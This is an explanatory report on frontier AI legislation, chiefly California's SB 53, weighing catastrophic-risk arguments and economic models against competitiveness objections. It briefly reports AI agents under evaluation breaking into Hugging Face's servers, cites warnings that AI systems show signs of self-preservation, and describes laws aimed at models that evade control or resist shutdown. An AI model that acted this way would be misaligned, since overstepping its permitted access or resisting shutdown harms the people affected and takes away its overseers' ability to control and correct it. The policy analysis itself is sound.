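# Catastrophic risk and economic competitiveness in frontier AI legislation

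## What frontier AI laws cover, and what "catastrophic risk" and "competitiveness" mean

Frontier AI legislation places duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters mainly fear that such models could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control. Opponents mainly worry that a jurisdiction that adopts these rules could lose AI companies to less restrictive ones, get new products late, or fall behind a rival such as China. California enacted the first American statute of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The European Union has its own duties for the largest models, and the US Congress has many competing bills before it.

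### Models, uses and developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a contract, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Lawmakers have several names for frontier models. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the "dual-use foundation models" of a Biden-era executive order with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The terms are meant to cover similar systems but are not synonyms, and systemic risk is a broader concept than catastrophic risk.

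Many state AI bills regulate "deployers", the businesses that use AI on their customers. SB 53 regulates the companies that make the models, which MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, singled out as what was new about it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this choice. A model that deceives people acquires that tendency in training, and a bank that later buys access to the model can hardly detect the tendency, let alone remove it, and may even be deceived itself. Rules on use also cover a very wide range of businesses. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because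 an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. By contrast, they count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems.

A more far-reaching proposal would apply the law to companies instead of models. Some dangers aren't tied to any single model, such as a foreign state stealing a poorly guarded algorithmic secret or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. The proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development.

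Legislatures have still mostly relied on counting computation. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why. Within a given type of model, training computation tracks capability closely. Regulators can define and check it fairly easily, and the largest amounts cost so much that the rules automatically exclude small firms. *Scaling laws*, the statistical regularities that link a model's inputs to its performance, even let governments make a rough guess at what the next model could do, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains.

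That link has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computation to answer a question, after training has finished. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold that California legislators had proposed that year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, considers other bases for a threshold, including features of the developer, the cost of the model, its measured ability at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the number of its commercial users.

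### How SB 53 turns "risk to humanity" into a legal test

A court cannot do much with a phrase like "risk to humanity". It has to decide whether a particular company broke a particular duty, and for that it needs quantities, causes and a standard of proof. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, supplies all of them. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

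- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many harms. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate deaths over a year would not qualify, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. A crash in share prices would not qualify either, because the statute does not count lost equity value as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from a model repeating weapons information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It does not cover biased hiring software.

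The figures are choices with no scientific basis. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its damage figure at $500 million, half the later figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the computing threshold has no scientific basis either, because no finding in machine learning shows that models above it are especially likely to be dangerous. They say its supporters meant it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

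SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition leaves open, among other questions, whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and has the main duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

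SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks a large developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must describe in the framework how it assesses and reduces those risks, publish the framework and follow it. Creating a catastrophic risk is not itself an offence under the law. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, if a company fails to publish or follow its framework, conceals an incident or misleads the public. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the large category. A judge would therefore mainly consider whether the developer did what it had written down, with little attention to whether the risk was too high. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices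 to be adequate to the risk.

The thresholds have had one real test, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a report for the local news site Mission Local, quotes a state emergency official who told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The statute's list of causes includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one fell short of the harm in the definition, which is fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

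*Existential risk*, by contrast, usually means the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. SB 53 has no separate category for it, but an extinction would pass the law's 50-person threshold, and most accounts of how AI might cause one involve the third cause on the list, a model that evades control. A legislator who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can still vote for SB 53 because of smaller catastrophes, such as a pathogen that kills sixty people. People who take extinction seriously tend to want duties that apply earlier, because the state could not collect a fine after an extinction.

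### From disclosure to prohibition

Those duties can be roughly ranked by how much they leave the developer to decide. Disclosure leaves the most, because the company decides what is safe enough and tells the public how it decided, as with SB 53's frameworks and the reports that accompany each new model. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the state when something goes wrong. California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

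In an independent audit, an outside party checks what a company says about itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they were complying with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they approach the use of third parties. ARI thinks that a private market for such audits does not yet exist and that government would have to conduct them at first.

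Government testing before release moves part of the judgement about a model's risks from the developer to the state. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, envisaged a federal testing role in the principles she published in October 2026 (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The burden on developers depends on whether they must pass the test. Testing is a more searching form of disclosure if they may release the model whatever the result, but a rule that requires a pass is a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a regulator could withhold approval: before training starts, before the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone could then copy and run), and before customers get access over the internet.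 The paper draws on the example of the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

Under a power to halt, unlike a licence, a developer may proceed until an official intervenes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes several versions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when those systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would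 go furthest, banning the release of superintelligent systems and pausing advanced development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. It defines superintelligence by abilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to switch the system off.

Liability is hard to place on this scale because the burden can be light or very heavy, depending on what a court decides and how much harm there was. A duty of care leaves the developer free to act and lets a court judge afterwards whether it took reasonable precautions. SB 1047 contained such a duty, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft in which Senate negotiators wanted to include one. The same draft would have given Washington the power to block releases, so a single bill may well combine several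 of these duties.

### Three things people call competitiveness

Objections to these duties usually invoke competitiveness, which can mean at least three things. One is a jurisdiction's *attractiveness to developers*, or whether AI companies base themselves there and keep their staff, investment and data centres there. Another is *access*, or whether residents and firms get new AI products as soon as people elsewhere do. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, was concerned with access when he argued that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Access may be worth more to a country than a home-grown developer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that competition may leave most of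 AI's economic value with its users rather than the companies that build it.

The remaining sense of competitiveness is a *lead over rivals*, which in American debates nearly always means China. A rule can serve this aim while directly hurting domestic companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a proposal in Congress to permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. American chipmakers would lose customers, but the proposal's backers think the ban is worth that loss.

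An episode from June 2026 shows that one of the three can change without the others. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching them off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Customers lost access overnight, but Anthropic's offices and data centres stayed where they were and the models were as capable as before. Repeated orders of this kind might eventually deter investors, but that would be a separate effect needing its own evidence.

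### Local costs, shared protection

Whichever sense is meant, the costs of a frontier rule fall mainly on the place that passes it, while much of the protection is shared by everyone. A pathogen or a runaway AI agent can harm people outside the state that failed to prevent it. Suppose a rule costs a country *C* and reduces the world's expected losses by *B*. If the country holds a share *s* of the people whom the rule protects, its own residents gain only *sB*. The world is better off whenever *B* exceeds *C*, but a government that counts only its own residents will act only if *sB* exceeds *C*. The United Kingdom has a little under one per cent of the world's population, so by this crude calculation a British rule's worldwide benefit would have to be more than a hundred times its cost before British residents gained on balance. For a US rule, the benefit would have to be about twenty-five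 times the cost.

The sum is crude because *B* depends heavily on who passes the rule. California can change what leading developers do because its courts have jurisdiction over them, whereas a country that only buys their products may bear the cost of a rule and change very little. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that strict, broad rules in Britain could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, while doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect them. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, similarly thinks governments can regulate domestic uses of AI but expects traditional regulation to be much less effective for development at the global frontier.

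### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- **February 2025:** At the Paris summit the emphasis moves from safety towards investment and adoption. Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic withdraws two models after a US government directive.
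- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation.

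## The case for binding rules on the ground of catastrophic risk

Supporters of binding rules for frontier developers usually argue that a frontier model could cause harm on a scale that nobody could undo or pay for, and that its developer would bear only part of that harm. In their view, a company that slowed down alone to prevent it would fall behind its rivals, and a company that promised to be careful could withdraw the promise. They also argue that conclusive proof of the danger might come only with the disaster, so the state has to act earlier and bind every frontier developer at once.

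### Vast harm at other people's expense

Supporters of binding rules point to different harms. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and then SB 53, started from crimes that people already attempt. He told the broadcaster KQED for *California Blinks* (2024) that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Yoshua Bengio, who with Geoffrey Hinton is one of the two most cited AI researchers, worries about the models themselves. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones cited Bengio's warning that AI systems already show signs of self-preservation. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and speaks of human extinction in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.

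Much of the argument depends on the harm being irreversible as well as large. A hospital can restore its computers after a cyberattack, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen or a model's weights once strangers have copied them.

A developer would pay for only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A court can take no more from a company than the company owns, and many victims would live abroad or struggle to prove which model had contributed to their loss. The developer has its own reasons to be careful, since a disaster could end its business and human extinction would kill its staff too. But if its own expected loss is smaller than the total expected loss to everyone, even a company that weighs its own gains and losses sensibly will take too much risk.

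### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 illustrates the next two premises, about competition and promises. The policy, first published in 2023, tied the safeguards Anthropic would use to the abilities of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter alone. Some further commitments apply only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

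Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected this pressure, though it conceded in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

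Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some observers concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because the pledge did affect behaviour while it was fairly easy to keep. In its own account of the change, Anthropic (2026) notes that the old policy had pushed it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

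Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. Its tests for biological risk had become ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick ones, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models were also beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. A law that bound all developers would ease the competitive problem, at least among the companies it covered, but it would not resolve the ambiguity in the tests or make that standard of security achievable.

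Even so, the company that had made the best-known voluntary pledge now recommends, in Version 3.0, that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. Two years earlier, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener had called the laboratories' voluntary commitments admirable but unenforceable.

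### Acting before the proof

Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped people with biological work, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. A legislature that waits for settled evidence about the current model may therefore only ever have evidence about older ones. Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, has said that a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving sector means noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

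The chance that evidence will arrive late is a weaker reason to act early if the early rules turn out to be wrong. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, says that a government that acts too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while one that acts too late may be unable to govern the technology at all. The essay favours building the state's capacity to govern AI now, whichever way the uncertainty resolves. California's 2024 legislative proposal illustrates the danger of locking in a bad rule, since a model as capable as o1-mini would probably have fallen below its computing threshold.

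### From the same premises to different laws

People who accept all of this still ask for quite different rules. SB 1047, which both Hinton and Bengio supported, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Wiener had already softened the bill by removing the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. After the veto, he turned to SB 53 and its disclosure duties.

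The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, asked for much more in September 2026. Under the recommendations listed in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), high-risk systems would need prior approval, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which now depends on their cooperation. The committee would also prohibit the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that may be able to evade human control. Its concerns are broader than those of most advocates of frontier rules, and much of its report covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* connects the report's discussion of loss of control to OpenAI's security incident of July 2026.

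ControlAI's Miotti complained in 2025 that the British government still had no bill while companies were rushing to build superintelligence. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on LabourList, a Labour-supporting but editorially independent news site, proposes outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence and setting up a regime to monitor development and enforce the ban. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government has declined to support a ban.

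The five premises imply that companies left alone will take too much risk, which is a reason to change what companies do but doesn't by itself justify a ban. People who favor only disclosure rules also believe that developers can make their models acceptably safe, and that publicity and fines for breaking their own published plans will make them do so. The premise about competition casts doubt on the second belief, because a company that writes its own plan can respond to a rival by writing a weaker one. People who favor prior approval believe that a regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

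The case for a ban also requires the premise that no available test or safeguard would give good enough grounds for thinking that people could control a superintelligent system. If a developer could provide those grounds, licensing would block the dangerous systems and allow the useful ones, and a ban would only add the loss of the useful ones. Supporters' wording reflects this premise, as in the LabourList article's phrase "uncontrollable superintelligence". Their case is therefore only as strong as the evidence that control would fail, and arguments about externalities or broken pledges cannot provide that evidence.

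### What a rule would have to achieve

A break-even calculation helps show what supporters of a particular rule must believe to think it worth its cost. Suppose the rule costs *C* a year and a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least *C*/*L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent a loss of $1 billion. The cost would be $5 million to $10 million for each of the five to ten American frontier companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted. To break even, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability of that loss by 5 percentage points, for example from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. That is a lot to ask, because it means preventing one such loss every twenty years on average.

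To include deaths, the calculation needs a value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives around $10 million as typical for the United States, and official US values are of the same order. At $10 million each, 10,000 deaths count as a loss of $100 billion, and the same rule covers its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of such a loss by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

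| Yearly cost of the rule | $1 billion loss | 10,000 deaths at $5 million each | 10,000 deaths at $10 million each | 10,000 deaths at $15 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 point | 0.02 points | 0.01 points | 0.007 points |
| $50 million | 5 points | 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 0.03 points |
| $500 million | 50 points | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| $5 billion | cannot break even | 10 points | 5 points | 3.3 points |

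The value of a life matters less here than the cost of the rule, because the two sides disagree about that cost by far more than a factor of three. A rule that requires paperwork from a few companies might belong in the top rows of the table, while one that delays useful products for millions of customers could easily belong in the last row.

The starting probability also matters, because a rule can't remove more risk than exists. If the yearly chance of an accident with 10,000 deaths is 1 per cent, the $50 million rule need only remove a twentieth of that risk to justify its cost. If the chance is one in 1,000, the rule must halve it, and if it is one in 10,000, even a perfect rule would cost more than it saved. A smaller harm requires a larger cut in probability. Fifty deaths, roughly the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, would count as $500 million, so the rule would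 have to cut the yearly probability by 10 percentage points. The economic case for a rule of this cost therefore depends on disasters far larger than the smallest ones the statute covers.

The required reduction also depends on whose deaths are counted. If the 10,000 victims were spread over the world in proportion to population, about 400 would be American. If Congress counted only those deaths, the required reduction would be 1.25 points instead of 0.05.

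### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The calculation becomes suspicious when the loss is extinction, because it seems to justify any rule, whatever it costs, as long as someone can describe a route from AI to extinction. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a $50 million rule would break even by cutting the yearly probability of extinction by less than one in a billion. A rule costing $50 billion a year would need a cut of less than one in a million. Nobody could measure either change. An opponent can make the same kind of argument by claiming that slower AI would delay a defence against some future plague and so raise the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

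Two American legal scholars gave useful replies in books that predate the current debate. Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), suggests calculating the probability of a disaster implied by what a government spends on preventing it, then asking whether that probability is believable. Advocates then have to defend a number and cannot rely on the size of the loss alone. Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), rejects the broad precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any possible harm, because precautions carry their own risks and the principle would forbid them too. He defends a narrower version for catastrophes. Where nobody can assign sensible probabilities, it can be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome, provided it is grave and preventing it does not cost too much or create comparable dangers.

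A duty to publish and follow a safety plan passes Sunstein's test fairly easily. A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify under that test, because one has to count the good the banned systems might have done, including the lives they might have saved.

Most holders of the catastrophic-risk view would add that the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10 per cent. That figure is based on guesses, not measurement, but it is far higher than one in a billion.

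### How much risk is growth worth?

The break-even sum counts the benefits of advanced AI only as part of a rule's cost. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs them directly in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 journal article. He imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for as long as she likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. She should continue while δ × *v* is less than *g*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6.

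Suppose *g* is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, which Jones chose only as illustrations. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, measured by the parameter γ. If γ is 1, she runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and she accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, she stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, she never starts under either value of γ. Two legislators who agree on the danger could therefore disagree about policy because they differ on the value of additional wealth.

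In a second version the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because a rich person gains very little from more money. The last column shows that if AI also doubled life expectancy, from 100 years to 200 in the model, a planner with γ of 2 would accept up to a 29 per cent risk of extinction. Longer lives and extinction are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units", and extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. Anyone who uses his paper to argue for a ban has to explain why AI would not bring such medical gains, or how people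 could get them from less dangerous systems.

Jones's model leaves out some things that matter to a legislator. Its planner can't spend money on safety research or wait until the risk has fallen, and Jones acknowledges that delay might be the best choice if these options were included. *The AI Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to temporary pauses. According to a correction added to the post in August 2025, a pause is optimal for some parameter values once an error in the code is fixed. Jones's model also has no companies, so it can help decide how much risk a society should accept, but it can't show whether competing developers would stop at that level.

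### Adopting a technology while learning whether it is dangerous

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, include companies in their model, in which every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so a society that adopts the technology gradually can learn more about the risk before committing itself.

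A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected lasting loss. That loss is weighted by the current probability assigned to a disaster ever happening, the rate at which it would arrive, and the chance of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman initially set these at 20 per cent, 5 per cent a year and one half, which multiply to give a weight of 0.5 per cent a year. They assume that the yearly damage in a sector would be between one and five times its output. With those numbers, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

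In the model, the better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth means faster-growing harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. The planner waits because she may not be able to reverse a mistake, not because she is averse to risk. The result holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

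In this model, companies adopt AI too quickly because each counts only its own share of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. The platform would then adopt AI early, although society would want it to adopt late. The model makes the second premise of the catastrophic-risk argument precise, but it assumes that companies ignore part of the harm and does not measure how much.

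The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. This assumption favours caution rather strongly, because waiting would teach people less if they learned mainly by using the technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites later work by Joshua Gans in which such learning generally favours faster adoption.

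Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies also differ from most frontier bills because they apply to the businesses that use AI. They consider a tax on using the new technology, ideally higher in sectors where companies ignore more of the harm, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors until the technology has proved relatively safe. They see these remedies as a foundation for the European Union's practice of regulating high-risk uses. SB 53 applies to the developer because its supporters fear disasters that could start anywhere, including in the developer's own laboratory before any sector has adopted the technology.

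## The case for holding back to stay competitive

People who oppose binding frontier rules on competitive grounds argue that a rule's costs begin when it takes effect, while its safety benefits are uncertain and legislators may later know enough to write a better one. They rarely claim that AI is harmless. At least six arguments support their position. These concern different senses of competitiveness and depend on different facts, so one can fail while another holds.

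Many of the best-known statements of this argument date from the summer of 2024 and concern SB 1047. According to Fortune (2024), that bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", and required them to undergo annual audits and certify their compliance to a new state division. SB 53 contains none of those duties, so even a strong objection to SB 1047 may be weak when applied to it.

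### Companies, staff and capital can move

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose SB 1047. He predicted that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). He also cited Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would make California less attractive to developers, and withholding models would reduce Californians' access to AI.

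The argument is more convincing for new investment than for existing offices. A company with thousands of staff in San Francisco is unlikely to move them all because of one law, but it can put its next research team or data centre elsewhere, and a founder can start a company elsewhere without having to move anything. A state could therefore lose a good deal of investment even if no company leaves.

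The argument holds only if moving frees the company from the rule. A law that covers anyone who sells to Californians still applies to a company that has moved to Texas. To escape it, the company must also give up its Californian customers, which makes sense only if compliance would cost more than the profit it earns from them. California has more than a tenth of the US population, so its market is harder to abandon than a small country's. The difference in regulation must also outweigh whatever keeps people where they are. Kwon wrote that many of the industry's leading developers and researchers live and work in California. That concentration is itself a reason to stay. He did not estimate how many would leave.

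### Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms

Suppose complying with a law takes a team of ten and costs $2 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $10 million. In his *Remarks* at the Paris AI summit, US vice president JD Vance (2025) said that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, smaller firms faced endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked European users. A firm has reason to leave a market when the fixed cost of staying exceeds the profit it would otherwise make there, and small firms reach that point first. Residents then lose access to some products, and the large companies that remain have fewer competitors.

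Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, applied the argument to SB 1047 in an essay for *Fortune*. Li (2024) predicted that the bill would do most damage to universities, the public sector and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the largest companies.

This requires the law to affect small organisations, and SB 1047 mostly didn't, because its threshold for training costs was $100 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it also had a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the main threshold but objected that they would cross it if government invested in public research on the scale she wanted. SB 53's revenue threshold would also spare the start-up in the example most of the cost.

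Small organisations could still suffer indirectly. Students and start-ups often build on open-weight models, which large developers train at their own expense and publish for anyone to use. If the law holds developers responsible for what others do with their models, they may stop publishing them, and those who cannot train their own would lose the most. Li wrote that no developer could predict every use of a model. She also feared that the bill's required shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", would discourage programmers from building on models that someone might later turn off.

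The Carnegie Endowment notes that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which largely answers the worry about a kill switch. On the other point, Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only "reasonable safeguards" against a few critical harms, such as mass casualties and large cyberattacks, and did not ask anyone to foresee every use. His correction is fair, but some burden on open models would probably remain. A developer can monitor customers who use its model over the internet and cut them off, but it can do neither once they have downloaded the weights. A serious duty to prevent misuse is therefore harder to meet for developers who publish weights, however carefully legislators word it.

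Delay can also act as a fixed cost, since a rich company can survive a long wait but a new one may run out of money. The FRONTIER Act would require annual independent audits of large developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the pseudonymous commentator amuse, compares a shortage of auditors to a shortage of bridge inspectors. If only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works much like a ban. But the bill would put its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by licensed outside bodies, only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. It would also have a government auditor check each year whether there were enough assessors.

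### Many sets of rules

Differing laws raise these costs. If a company spends *a* on the safety work that every law requires and *b* on the requirements specific to each of *n* laws, its total cost is *a* + *nb*. If *a* is $2 million and *b* is $100,000, complying with fifty state laws would cost $7 million. That would take 70 per cent of the start-up's revenue if the laws covered it, but would still be negligible for the $20 billion company.

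No single state has much reason to prevent this, because each legislature considers how its law affects its own residents and largely ignores the costs it adds for companies and customers elsewhere. Supporters of regulation make the same complaint about developers, saying that they consider only their own share of the harm.

OpenAI's letter relied heavily on this argument. Kwon wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" and said states would compete with Washington for the few people who understand chemical, biological and nuclear risks. After the veto, OpenAI again told Governor Newsom that consistent federal rules would help start-ups and preserve the American lead over China. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* warned Congress that states were importing European-style rules and might apply them in a way that cost even more than the originals.

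The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the case for holding back in October 2026, two days after Senator Cantwell published her framework for federal standards, testing and audits. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londoño, 2026) argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". It called a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

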